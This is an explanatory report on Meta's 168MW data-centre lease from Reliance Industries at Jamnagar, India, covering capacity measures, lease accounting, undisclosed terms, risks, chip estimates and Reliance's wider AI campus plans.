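# Meta's lease of a 168MW AI data centre from Reliance Industries in Jamnagar, India

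## Data-centre leases, megawatts and the two companies

On 10 June 2026 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it would lease a data centre in Jamnagar, a city in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Reliance Industries, India's largest private-sector company, will build and run it. The companies put its capacity at 168 megawatts (MW) and expect it to handle artificial-intelligence (AI) work alongside Meta's ordinary services. How much computing the site will provide, and how much of the cost Meta will pay, depends on the meaning of a few terms that the industry uses rather loosely.

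### What 168 megawatts measures

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. The computers, called servers, stand in racks about the size of a large refrigerator, next to storage systems and the switches that connect them. In an AI data centre, the servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do huge numbers of calculations at once and give off a lot of heat. The server halls are surrounded by the cooling plant, a substation, batteries that supply electricity when a power cut begins and, usually, diesel generators that take over from the batteries.

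Servers draw about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, and storage and networking draw up to another 10%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling takes about 7% at an efficient site belonging to a hyperscaler (a company such as Meta, Google, Microsoft or Amazon that runs computing at very large scale across many data centres), but can take over 30% at a less efficient corporate site.

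The industry sizes data centres by the megawatt because the power supply and cooling limit what equipment a building can hold. They also last much longer than the chips, which owners replace every few years, so chip counts are a less useful measure. Floor area is a poor guide to what a building can do because racks vary widely in how much power they draw. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that the most common rack still draws 4 to 5 kilowatts, while a few new sites fill their halls with racks that draw more than 30. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a single advanced rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

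A megawatt measures the rate at which energy is supplied. A site drawing 168MW all year would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours, or 0.3% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the IEA gives for all the world's data centres in 2025. Real consumption will be lower, at least at first, because, the IEA says, operators fill their halls gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they initially need.

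At 168MW, the Jamnagar building is large for a data centre but about average for a big AI site. IFP, an American think tank, equates 100MW with the power that roughly 75,000 homes require, so 168MW would supply about 126,000. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), only 24% of the surveyed facilities had at least 30MW for their computing equipment. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the big AI sites, counts 96 with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW), an average of 157MW.

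### IT load and total power

Those comparisons are ambiguous because a figure in megawatts can refer to a site's total power or only to its IT load, the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. The rest is used for cooling and lighting or lost in the electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of this overhead, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. If a site consumes 130 units in a year and 100 of them reach the IT equipment, its PUE is 1.3.

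For sizing a building, the ratio at full load matters more than the yearly average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a default "peak PUE" of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) and Meta's own announcement both give "168 MW capacity" without specifying whether this is the IT load or the site total. If it is the IT load, the whole site needs about 202MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 235MW at 1.4. If it is the total, the IT equipment gets 140MW or 120MW. Meta could therefore have 168MW for computing or as little as 120MW, a difference of 40%. Landlords often quote IT load, since that is what a tenant can use, but whether that applies to Jamnagar is a guess.

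The AI chips receive only part of the IT load. For a site that uses a recent Nvidia system throughout, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads: 1.53 for the other parts inside each server, 1.14 for equipment between servers and 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, so about 41% of the site's peak power reaches the GPUs.

Donnellan and colleagues put the average PUE for 2026 at 1.52. The average falls to 1.36 in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), which gives larger sites more weight. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. These figures don't transfer easily to a hot place like Jamnagar. The lowest often depend on cool outside air or evaporating water, and PUE doesn't measure water use. Donnellan and colleagues advise using PUE to track one site over time, not to rank a few different ones.

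### Building, leasing or renting

A hyperscaler that wants more capacity can build a data centre, lease one and fill it with its own servers, or rent computing from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its machines over the internet. The bills normally fall like this:

| Route | Who pays for the building | Who pays for the servers | Who pays for the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and own | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler |
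| Lease a building | The landlord, who recovers the cost through rent | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, usually on top of the rent |
| Rent computing | The cloud provider, or the provider's own landlord | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, who includes it in the price |

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT load costs $38bn, with $12bn for the building, land and utility works and $26bn for servers and networking. A tenant who brings its own servers therefore avoids only the smaller cost, so the second column matters less than it might seem to. At the same rates, 168MW of IT load would cost about $2.0bn for the building, land and utility works and $4.4bn for the equipment. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, so these figures show rough proportions, not a price for Jamnagar.

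Leasing mainly saves the tenant time and lets it use someone else's capital at the start. The landlord may already have the land, permits and a source of power, which can take years to assemble. Foley (2026), an American law firm's survey of the industry, separates developers, who secure land and manage construction, from operators, who run the finished site. Reliance is to do both jobs at Jamnagar and supply the power and network connection. In return, the tenant pays the landlord's profit for as long as the lease runs. Cloud capacity is often quicker to obtain than a lease, but its price also includes the provider's profit on the servers.

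Meta uses all three routes. At the end of 2025 it owned servers and network equipment that had cost $98.0bn and buildings that had cost $55.6bn. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, also lists $237.67bn of binding contracts, mostly for other companies' cloud capacity and for its own servers and data centres. That total excludes its leases.

### Kinds of lease

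Reliance calls Jamnagar Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India. Under a built-to-suit lease, the landlord designs and constructs the building for one named tenant, who normally commits before work starts, whereas many data-centre landlords let space in halls that suit a wide range of tenants. The tenant gets the layout and cooling its servers need, and the landlord can borrow against the promised income. Because the building may be hard to let to anyone else, the landlord will want a long lease. According to BTW Media, Meta signed about $68bn of data-centre leases in July 2026 alone, for terms of 18 to 20 years.

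Accountants divide leases differently, by asking whether the tenant has in substance bought the asset. Under the American rules that Meta follows, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests:

- ownership passes to the tenant at the end;
- the tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy;
- the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life;
- the payments, discounted to today's value, come to nearly all of what the asset is worth;
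- the asset is so specialised that the landlord will have no other use for it afterwards.

Every other lease is an operating lease. The lease of a built-to-suit data centre would probably not meet the last test if another hyperscaler could move into the building. Most of Meta's existing lease liabilities are on operating leases.

Whether a lease is classed as an operating lease or a finance lease affects when the tenant records its expenses. In a hypothetical example, a tenant pays rent of $100m at the end of each year for 15 years, and the interest rate is 4.3%. The payments have a present value of about $1.09bn, and the tenant records a debt of that size under either type of lease. With an operating lease, it records an expense of $100m every year. With a finance lease, it records interest plus a fifteenth of the asset's value, which comes to about $119m in the first year and $77m in the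 last.

Meta would pay the same cash on the same schedule under a finance lease or an operating lease, but it would report the payments differently. Meta counts "principal payments on finance leases" as capital expenditure (capex, the money it spends on long-lived assets), so about $53m of the first year's $100m would be capex under a finance lease. None of it would be capex under an operating lease, although the rent would still reduce the cash from Meta's operations. The capex figure alone leaves out most of what Meta spends on leased buildings.

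A lease also creates no debt on the balance sheet until it commences, normally when the landlord hands over the space. Before that, it appears only in a note. Meta had $182.88bn of leases that hadn't commenced at the end of March 2026 and $278.99bn three months later, according to BTW Media. Meta has committed to pay this money but hasn't yet paid it, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet.

### Reliance and Meta before June 2026

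Reliance is an unusual landlord by American standards, and few data-centre developers could offer a tenant power and a national fibre network from within the same group. It explores for oil and gas, refines oil and makes petrochemicals, and its main refinery is at Jamnagar. It also runs shops, media businesses, a solar and hydrogen division and India's largest mobile network. In the year to March 2026, Reliance Industries had revenue of $124.0bn and a net profit of $10.1bn. Its telecoms and digital subsidiary, Jio Platforms, had 524.4 million subscribers that March, according to The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026), and only China Mobile has more in a single country.

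In 2020, the Indian news site Firstpost described India as Facebook's largest market by number of users. Meta now calls the country one of its largest and fastest-growing communities.

The two companies' first major deal came in April 2020, when Facebook (Meta's name until 2021) invested $5.7bn in Jio Platforms. Facebook's announcement, *Facebook Invests $5.7 Billion in India's Jio Platforms* (Fischer and Mohan, 2020), did not mention data centres and presented the deal mainly as a way to reach India's 60 million small businesses. Under the plan, customers would find local shops through JioMart, Reliance's shopping service, and order from them on WhatsApp.

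Accounts of Meta's stake in Jio differ slightly, mostly because it has changed. *FB acquires 9.99% of Reliance Jio for US$5.7bn* (2020), from the Indian government's business portal IndBiz, put it at 9.99%. Firstpost's *Facebook invests Rs 43,574 cr in Reliance Jio for 9.99% stake* (2020) adds that this was on a fully diluted basis, counting shares that Jio might still have to issue. By June 2026 the stake was 9.98%. After Jio's stock-market listing in October it was 9.69%, against 64.48% for Reliance and 7.50% for Google, according to Business Today's *Who owns Jio Platforms?* (2026). All three holdings shrank by the same proportion, about 3%, with the listing, as would happen if Jio had issued new shares and none of the three had sold.

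Meta part-owns Jio, a subsidiary of its future landlord, Reliance Industries. The stake gives Meta an interest in Jio's fibre network, which Reliance lists among the site's attractions. It gives Meta no obvious claim on the data centre, since the agreement is with the parent company.

Jamnagar first came up in March 2025, when the technology news site The Information reported that Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were each talking to Reliance about AI partnerships. Dey and Shah (2025) summarised the report for Reuters in *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports*. They wrote that Reliance had discussed running both companies' models in a three-gigawatt data centre it planned to build in Jamnagar. One aim of running OpenAI's models there was to keep Indian customers' data in India. The account rests on The Information's unnamed sources, because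 Meta declined to comment and OpenAI and Reliance did not immediately reply.

A smaller but definite agreement followed on 29 August 2025. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025) set out a joint venture to sell businesses AI tools that use Llama, Meta's family of openly downloadable models. The partners committed about $100m, 70% of it from Reliance and 30% from Meta. Their shareholdings follow the same split, Reliance told the stock exchanges in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2025). Reliance holds its stake through a new AI subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence. About two months later, the subsidiary announced that it had incorporated the venture as Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited, according to Inc42's *RIL, Meta To Jointly Invest INR 855 Cr In AI Joint Venture*.

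Meta's share of the 2025 venture was about $30m, far less than either the Jio investment or the likely cost of a 168MW building. The venture was meant to provide Meta's models to Indian businesses, with Reliance finding the customers. Under the June 2026 lease, Meta is itself the customer, and the computing is for its own products.

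## What Meta and Reliance agreed in June 2026

Neither company has published the lease. Most public information about it comes from two press releases issued on 10 June 2026, one from each company, which match in outline but differ in some details.

### The published terms

Reliance Industries will build a 168MW data centre at Jamnagar and lease it to Meta. Reliance promises delivery "within two years", or by June 2028 if the period runs from the announcement. Meta gives no delivery date. It describes the 168MW as the site's first phase, and both companies mention an option to expand.

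Reliance will design and build the data centre, manage its utilities, supply renewable power and network connections, and provide what it calls "fully managed operational services". Meta will lease the capacity and says it will also pay the full cost of the site's energy and water. Reliance doesn't mention who pays for those, but there is little reason to doubt Meta's account, since tenants usually pay for electricity.

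The delivery date is less firm than it looks, because a data centre can count as "delivered" before the whole building is ready. When Sify Technologies, an Indian data-centre company, opened a campus outside Chennai, its promotional video listed the first tower's capacity as over 43MW. But one of its executives told investors that 26MW was ready for service, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Sify opens second Chennai data center campus in Tamil Nadu, India*. Reliance could likewise hand over Jamnagar one hall at a time. Quartz reports that the site can expand once construction finishes, but Reliance's announcement doesn't tie the expansion option to the end of construction.

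News reports also disagree about the day of the announcement. TNW's *Meta signs its first India data-centre deal* gives Tuesday. Quartz gives Wednesday, as does PSU Watch's *Reliance, Meta partner to develop AI-enabled Data Centre in Gujarat's Jamnagar*, which adds that Reliance informed the stock exchanges that day. The time difference probably explains the disagreement, since Moneycontrol Hindi's *Reliance और Meta ने मिलाया हाथ* (2026) was online by 09:19 Indian time on Wednesday 10 June, when it was still 20:49 on Tuesday in California, where Meta has its headquarters.

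### Where the two announcements differ

Reliance Industries describes Jamnagar as Meta's first built-to-suit data-centre capacity in India, while Meta describes it as its first "AI-enabled" data centre there. These claims differ because a building commissioned for Meta could hold ordinary servers, and Meta could rent an AI-ready hall in a shared building. "AI-enabled" has no agreed definition, though a building with enough power and cooling for dense racks of GPUs would usually qualify.

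Both companies published a quotation from Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, but the wording differs. In Reliance's version, nobody in India had ever built a data centre to order "for a global technology leader of Meta's scale". Meta's version has "AI data centre", which narrows the claim to buildings meant for AI. Reliance's wording covers data centres of every kind, so it would also have to hold for any built for Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Neither company explains the difference, and "of Meta's scale" is vague enough to make both versions hard to disprove.

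It is also slightly unclear how much of the building Meta will occupy. Meta writes that Reliance will build a 168MW data centre "which Meta will lease". Reliance writes that Meta "will lease capacity from the facility", which could also describe a larger building with other tenants. Meta will probably take all 168MW, since Reliance would have no obvious reason to design a building around Meta and then lease part of it to someone else.

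The companies also describe the purpose differently. Meta stresses computing close to its Indian users, while Reliance says the site will serve Meta's "global infrastructure", including its core business and its AI work. The site can do both, but the balance between them could affect Meta's tax. Until 2047, India exempts foreign cloud providers from some tax when they run overseas workloads from Indian data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Taps Reliance for First India AI Data Center* (2026). Neither company mentioned the exemption in its announcement, so it is unclear whether Meta expects to benefit.

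Meta and Reliance describe Meta's role only as that of a tenant, and neither mentions Meta putting any money into the building. Both still call the deal a partnership, and Meta also calls it an "investment".

### Whether Jamnagar is Meta's first data centre in India

Some news reports claimed more than the companies did. TNW's headline calls Jamnagar Meta's first data-centre deal of any kind in India, and Moneycontrol Hindi describes it as the country's first AI data centre. The second claim is hard to defend, because Sify's campus outside Chennai could already supply 130 kilowatts (kW) to a single rack, according to Data Center Dynamics, and normally only AI equipment needs nearly that much power.

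TNW's version conflicts with two earlier reports. The first dates from 2024, when Meta was still serving its Indian users from a data centre in Singapore. The Economic Times and other Indian newspapers reported that Meta had agreed to take space at a Chennai campus run by Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, the American data-centre landlord Digital Realty and the Canadian investor Brookfield. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta to lease Digital Connexion data center in Chennai*, the newspapers said the two sides reached the deal in Jamnagar in early March, during pre-wedding celebrations for Ambani's son Anant that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attended. Local newspapers had also reported that Meta was considering 10 to 20MW in India for Reels, its short-video product. Meta and Reliance declined to comment.

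If that deal went through, Jamnagar is not Meta's first leased capacity in India. It could still be the first built-to-suit capacity, because Digital Connexion had already opened its first 20MW building in Chennai and Meta would have been moving into space that someone else had designed. Meta's "AI-enabled" claim would probably still be accurate too, if the Chennai servers mainly stored and delivered video.

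The second report is harder to reconcile with Reliance's wording. In November 2025 the Economic Times reported that Meta would lease a 500MW data centre from Sify at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Sify would spend 152.66bn rupees (about $1.6bn) on everything up to the racks, and Meta would be the end user, according to Outlook Business' *Meta, Sify Technologies to Set Up Gigantic 500MW Data Centre in Vizag*. Outlook Business called it the first time Meta would lease large-scale data infrastructure in India. A 500MW data centre with a single intended tenant sounds very much like built-to-suit capacity, and it would have about three times the capacity of Jamnagar.

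But it isn't clear that Meta ever signed with Sify. CIO Insider's *Meta to Collaborate with Sify Technologies* (2025) said only that Meta was "expected" to work with Sify, and *Meta set to lease 500 MW data centre from Sify in Visakhapatnam* said the two companies were in "advanced discussions". Sify's project itself is moving ahead. In July 2026 Andhra Pradesh granted it another 25 acres for a second phase, according to w.media's *Andhra Pradesh allocates extra 25-acres for Sify’s 500 MW DC* (2026), but the grant doesn't show whether Meta will be the tenant.

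The June 2026 announcements are some evidence that Meta had not signed a binding lease on 500MW at Visakhapatnam. If it had, its lawyers and Reliance's would presumably have objected to "first built-to-suit" and "first AI-enabled". So the companies' two claims are probably accurate as worded. TNW's broader claim depends on whether Meta ever took the space in Chennai, which neither company has confirmed.

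### What the companies have not disclosed

The missing terms include most of what an investor would want to know:

- the rent, and the currency it is in;
- the length of the lease and any right to renew it;
- when either side can end it early, and what that would cost;
- the size and price of the expansion, and which side can call for it;
- the work that Meta will run there;
- who will buy the servers;
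- whether 168MW is the IT load or the site's total power.

TechRepublic noted that the companies had not disclosed the deal's value, the specific workloads or the amount of any further capacity. It also said the timetable was undisclosed, although Reliance had given its two-year limit.

Dey (2026), in *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat*, calls the deal a "long-term lease", though neither company used that phrase. It is a fair guess, given the cost of a building designed for one tenant and the 18-to-20-year terms that Meta accepted on other data-centre leases the following month.

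It is not clear whether Meta or Reliance will buy the servers. A tenant normally brings its own, but Reliance has promised "fully managed" services, which could cover the computers as well as the building. At Visakhapatnam, the parties were reportedly still working out the investment in racks and processors. The rest of this section assumes that Meta will own the servers at Jamnagar.

The companies did not say whether the 168MW refers to IT load. The launch announcement for Reliance's joint venture in Chennai, which the Australian news agency AAP carried, did specify this, giving the campus "up to 100 megawatts of critical IT load capacity". But Reliance's partners there, Digital Realty and Brookfield, deal with data-centre tenants all the time and may simply have been more careful with the term, so the omission at Jamnagar is not evidence for either reading.

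When Reliance and Meta set up their AI joint venture in 2025, Reliance published the sum and each partner's share. It did not publish a sum for the lease, which is probably a far bigger commitment.

Little seems to have come out since. FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026) reproduces Ambani's speech to Reliance's shareholders on 19 June 2026. In the passage on AI partnerships, he discussed the joint venture with Meta but not the nine-day-old lease. Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026) shows that Reliance's managers didn't mention the lease either in their prepared remarks on the company's results on 30 October. They covered oil, telecoms, shops and media, and left the energy business for questions. There is no sign of a published amendment.

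If the agreement was binding by the end of June 2026, the Jamnagar lease should be part of the $278.99bn of leases in Meta's accounts that had not yet commenced, but nobody can work out one building's rent from that total.

### Who carries which risk

Reliance designs and builds the site, so it has the most direct reason to avoid construction delays. A tenant normally starts paying when it gets the space, and until then Reliance would earn nothing on the money it had spent. Reliance has the finances to withstand a delay. At Epoch AI's mostly American rates, the building, land and utility works would cost about $2.0bn, or 13% of the $15.2bn that Reliance spent on capital projects in the year to March 2026. The rating agency S&P rates Reliance's debt at A-, two notches above the Indian government's, according to FinTech BizNews.

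Meta would also lose money from a delay, especially if it had already bought the servers. Equipment for 168MW of IT load would cost about $4.4bn at the same rates. If servers last five years, six months in storage would waste a tenth of their working life, worth about $440m. Meta could limit the loss by sending the servers to another site. Leases of this kind often require the landlord to pay for late delivery and let the tenant end the lease after a final deadline, but without the contract it is impossible to know whether Reliance accepted either condition. Meta might also have to pay for a delay it caused by changing the design during construction.

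**Energy prices.** Meta bears the risk of higher energy prices, if "full cost" means what it seems to mean. Each rise of one US cent per kilowatt-hour would add $14.7m a year to the cost of running a site that draws 168MW all year. Reliance will supply the power and may generate it at its own plants. In that case Meta would have no outside utility's bill to check, and "cost" could mean Reliance's cost of generation, a market tariff or a price that the two companies fixed in advance. A fixed price would put much of the risk back on Reliance.

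A landlord that doesn't pay for electricity also has less reason to save it. Suppose the IT equipment draws 168MW all year and the PUE is 1.4, when better cooling could have brought it down to 1.2. The site would use an extra 294 gigawatt-hours a year, which at a hypothetical 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $24m to Meta's annual bill. Tenants can protect themselves by writing a maximum PUE into the lease. Meta designs efficient data centres of its own and would know to ask for a limit, but it may not have got one.

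If Meta owns the servers, it bears the loss when better chips make them obsolete. The building can also become outdated, because each generation of racks tends to need more power and different cooling. In ten years, Meta may be renting halls that don't suit its newest machines. The contract determines who would pay to refit them. After the lease ends, Reliance would have to deal with an outdated building.

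Meta presumably owes rent whether or not it fills the halls, so a fall in its need for computing would hurt Meta first for as long as the lease binds it. The companies did not disclose the lease's length or exit terms, which matter more to Reliance than almost any other missing detail. With a 20-year lease and no early exit, Reliance's rent would be close to payments on a bond backed by Meta. If Meta could leave after seven years, Reliance might have to find another very large tenant for a building designed around Meta's servers.

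The expansion option probably favours Meta, because in leases the tenant usually holds such options. Meta could take more space if demand grows, without being obliged to, while Reliance keeps land and power available. Meta may be paying a fee for that, or the option may only be an agreement to discuss expansion.

A Reliance retail manager said in October that the rupee had "depreciated significantly", according to Reliance Industries. If the rent is in rupees, a falling rupee makes the lease cheaper for Meta in dollars, while Reliance bears the higher price of any imported cooling and electrical equipment. If the rent is in dollars, Reliance gains from the fall.

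There is no public information on what happens if the power or cooling fails. Reliance will run both, so Meta would normally expect a rent reduction after an outage, but such reductions tend to be small compared with the value of the lost computing.

### How much electricity and how many chips

If 168MW is the site's total power, the most it could use in a year is 1.47 terawatt-hours (TWh), by drawing 168MW for all 8,760 hours. If 168MW is the IT load, cooling and losses add to it, and the maximum rises to 1.77TWh with an average PUE of 1.2, or 2.06TWh with 1.4. Data centres rarely run at full load. At 80%, an illustrative figure, a site with 168MW of total power would use about 1.18TWh.

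The number of chips takes more guesswork. The estimate below uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, because Reliance is installing GB300 chips in its own AI data centre at Jamnagar. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each rack draws 130kW at its peak, the density that Sify's Chennai campus can support.
- For every 100 watts that go to the racks, another 14 go to network and other equipment between them. The ratio is Epoch AI's.
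- Meta fills the whole site with these racks and keeps no spare power.
- If 168MW is the total, the peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4, Epoch AI's two defaults.

| | 168MW is the IT load | 168MW is the total, peak PUE 1.2 | 168MW is the total, peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for all IT equipment | 168MW | 140MW | 120MW |
| Power for the GPU racks | 147MW | 123MW | 105MW |
| Racks | about 1,130 | about 940 | about 810 |
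| GPUs | about 82,000 | about 68,000 | about 58,000 |

The estimate therefore changes by between 14,000 and 24,000 GPUs depending on whether the 168MW is IT load or the site's total power. If each rack drew 140kW, every count would fall by 7%. The least realistic assumption is that Meta fills the site with GPUs, since Reliance expects the building to support Meta's core business as well as AI. If ordinary servers took half of the IT load, the range would fall to between 29,000 and 41,000 GPUs. By 2028 Meta will probably also be installing newer chips, from Nvidia or another maker, with a different power draw.

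Ambani's speech to shareholders allows a rough check. He said the first 120MW of Reliance's own AI data centre at Jamnagar could grow to the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s, measured by speed at inference (running trained models). The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that the industry often uses as a unit of comparison. Under the assumptions above, 120MW would hold between 42,000 and 58,000 GB300 chips, so each would have to match 3.4 to 4.8 H100s. That is plausible for inference, where newer chips gain speed by calculating with less precise numbers. Scaled to 168MW, Reliance's figure comes to about 280,000 H100 equivalents.

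## Reliance's AI data-centre campus at Jamnagar

Meta's data centre will be part of a campus that Reliance was already planning for its own AI business. Published figures for the campus's capacity range from 120MW to 3GW. At the end of October 2026, Reliance was still finishing its first 44MW.

### From three gigawatts to a first phase

In March 2025, Dey and Shah described Jamnagar as a planned three-gigawatt site that would be the largest data centre in the world. Its capacity would be about 18 times that of Meta's building and more than twice the 1.4GW that Outlook Business' *Meta Platforms partners Reliance Industries to build its first AI-ready data centre* gives for all the data centres in India. The March report included no budget or completion date.

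Mukesh Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence, the subsidiary building the campus, at the annual shareholders' meeting on 29 August 2025, according to Firstpost's *Full text* (2025). After the company's results that October, Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, said that Reliance Intelligence would invest in AI and its infrastructure, and that Jio would sell the products. Outlook Money, which reported his remarks, called the Jamnagar site "gigawatt-scale" and said that Reliance was setting it up with Google Cloud.

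"Gigawatt-scale" could mean one gigawatt or three. In November 2025 Reliance signed a memorandum of understanding, which is normally non-binding, for a 1GW data centre in Andhra Pradesh. Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* called this a "twin" to Jamnagar, which suggests that Reliance then had about one gigawatt in mind for Jamnagar too, at least at first. Tech Times' *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* still gave a planned total of three gigawatts in June 2026, without attributing it to anyone.

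At India's AI summit in February 2026, Reliance promised to invest 10 trillion rupees (about $110bn) over seven years. Goulart (2026) reported in *Reliance Industries to Invest $110B in Data Centers Across India* that the money was for data centres and AI services around the country, and that the first data centre was already under development at Jamnagar. None of the announcements gives a separate budget for Jamnagar.

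The $110bn pledge averages $15.7bn a year, slightly more than the Reliance group spent on capital projects in the year to March 2026. At Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt, which are mostly American, the pledge would pay for about 2.9GW of data centres, including servers. Reliance would therefore need roughly the whole sum to equip three gigawatts at Jamnagar, unless its tenants bought many of the servers.

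### The June 2026 shareholders' meeting

On 19 June 2026 Reliance gave its shareholders a much smaller and more definite figure, promising to commission "the first 120 megawatts" at Jamnagar by the end of the year, according to the speech in Reliance Industries' *Growth is Life*. Reliance was also bringing into service an initial fleet of Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s when running trained models. At the ratios estimated in the previous section, that would be about 16,000 to 22,000 GB300s.

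Press reports differ on who made the announcement. *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026) attributes it to Mukesh Ambani, while Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) attributes it to his son Akash.

Reliance seems to use the imprecise phrase "sovereign AI backbone" to mean computing that an Indian company owns and runs in India, so that customers can keep their data in the country. The project still depends on foreign technology, since the chips come from Nvidia and some of the models will come from Meta.

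### What Reliance has built

Reliance gave its latest update on progress at its results meeting on 30 October 2026. Sachin Salgaonkar, a Bank of America analyst, asked where the company would direct its capital spending over the next year and suggested data centres as one possibility. According to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), V Srikanth, the chief financial officer, answered that 44MW would be finished in "the next four to six months", or between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He said Reliance was also "thinking about another 120-megawatt", but that this would "take some time".

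Srikanth did not say where the 44MW was, but the June figures suggest it was at Jamnagar. If 120MW can hold the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, then 75,000 would need 45MW, so the 44MW is probably for the initial fleet of chips.

Srikanth's "another" 120MW may be the phase promised for December or a later one. Either way, Reliance will probably miss its deadline. The most charitable explanation is that the June promise covered only the halls, with their power and cooling, while Srikanth was counting capacity with chips installed. But unless he meant a later phase, Reliance would hardly be "thinking about" 120MW of halls that were two months from completion.

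The power supply is also due too late for a December opening. Reliance said in June that the site would run entirely on its own solar power from Kutch, a district to the north. At the October meeting, Karan Suri, who spoke for the energy business, said he expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027. Any halls that open before then will need electricity from another source.

### Whether Meta's 168MW is additional

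Meta's building is almost certainly separate from Reliance's 120MW. However, a site with an IT load of 120MW and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs exactly 168MW in total, so the two figures could in principle describe the same building.

The dates and the ownership of the chips make that very unlikely. Reliance promised its own phase for the end of 2026 and Meta's building for June 2028. It is also filling its own halls with GPUs it has bought. In October, Srikanth listed a project for "one of the hyperscalers" as "in addition" to the 44MW and the 120MW. He said Reliance would supply the building, electricity and telecoms, and the hyperscaler would pay for the GPUs.

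He did not name the hyperscaler, but Meta fits best because Reliance had announced the same set of services for it in June. If he meant Meta, his answer also establishes who will buy the GPUs for its building, which the June announcements did not specify.

The 44MW, the 120MW and Meta's 168MW add up to 332MW, about 11% of three gigawatts. If the 44MW is part of the 120MW, the total is 288MW. The table compares each announcement with its status at the end of October 2026.

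| Announced | Project | Capacity | Due | Budget | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Whole Jamnagar campus | 3GW | No date | None given | Identified phases total about 0.3GW |
| October 2025 | Jamnagar campus with Google Cloud | "Gigawatt-scale" | No date | None given | Google's share unknown |
| February 2026 | Data centres and AI services across India | Gigawatt-scale sites | Early 2033 | About $110bn | Jamnagar under development |
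| 10 June 2026 | Meta's building | 168MW | June 2028 | None given | Apparently under way |
| 19 June 2026 | Reliance's first phase | 120MW | End of 2026 | None given | 44MW due by the end of April 2027 |
| 30 October 2026 | "Another" Reliance phase, or the June phase delayed | 120MW | No date | None given | Still being planned |

### Why Jamnagar

Jamnagar is an emerging data-centre market. The property consultancy Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* ranks Mumbai first, describes Chennai and Hyderabad as gaining strength, and lists Jamnagar among the "new growth corridors".

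Reliance Industries gives five reasons for choosing the site: its ability to deliver the project there, renewable energy, water, Jio's fibre network and the submarine-cable landing stations on India's west coast. The first is probably the most important. Reliance runs what it calls the world's largest single-location refining complex at Jamnagar, and its solar-panel and battery factories are part of a 5,000-acre complex there. It already has engineers and contractors in the area who are used to very large projects, and it knows the local authorities. A developer new to the district would have to start by buying land and negotiating for power.

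Jamnagar's distance from India's big cities matters less for AI than for some other uses. Light travels about 200km through fibre in a millisecond, so a 1,000km cable route adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user waiting several seconds for an answer will not notice the delay. It might matter to a stock exchange or to a company that needs its servers close to many other networks, which is one reason Mumbai still leads the market.

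The site's remoteness is a commercial drawback for Reliance because there would be few other large users nearby to take over the space if Meta left.

### Project Waterworth

Meta is also planning a submarine cable, Project Waterworth, that will connect Jamnagar to its data centres abroad. When it announced the project in February 2025, Meta said the cable would be more than 50,000km long and link the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and other regions. It expected the work to take several years.

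Outlook Business reports that the Waterworth submarine cable will link Jamnagar "directly" to Meta's global network, but does not say when. "Directly" does not necessarily mean that the cable will come ashore there. Meta could bring it to a landing station elsewhere on the west coast and use Jio's network to carry the traffic overland to Jamnagar. Reliance's announcement mentions Jio's fibre and the western landing stations but not Waterworth.

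The data centre could open before the Waterworth cable is ready, because other submarine cables already land on India's west coast. Waterworth would matter most if Meta used Jamnagar for work from other countries, as Reliance's phrase "global infrastructure" suggests. Copying large training datasets between continents needs far more international capacity than answering Indian users' questions.

### Other users of the campus

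Meta is the only outside company whose capacity at Jamnagar has been announced. Google Cloud is the other major company connected to the site, but its role is unclear. The phrase "in partnership with" could mean that Google will rent space there, supply technology to Reliance, or both. When Reliance described its Google partnership to shareholders in June 2026, it mentioned free access to Google's AI Pro service for Jio customers, but not any use of Jamnagar capacity by Google.

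OpenAI's involvement is even more doubtful, since the only sign of it is the report of talks in March 2025. By October 2026 ChatGPT was helping viewers find programmes on JioHotstar, Reliance's streaming service, but that doesn't require OpenAI to have servers at Jamnagar.

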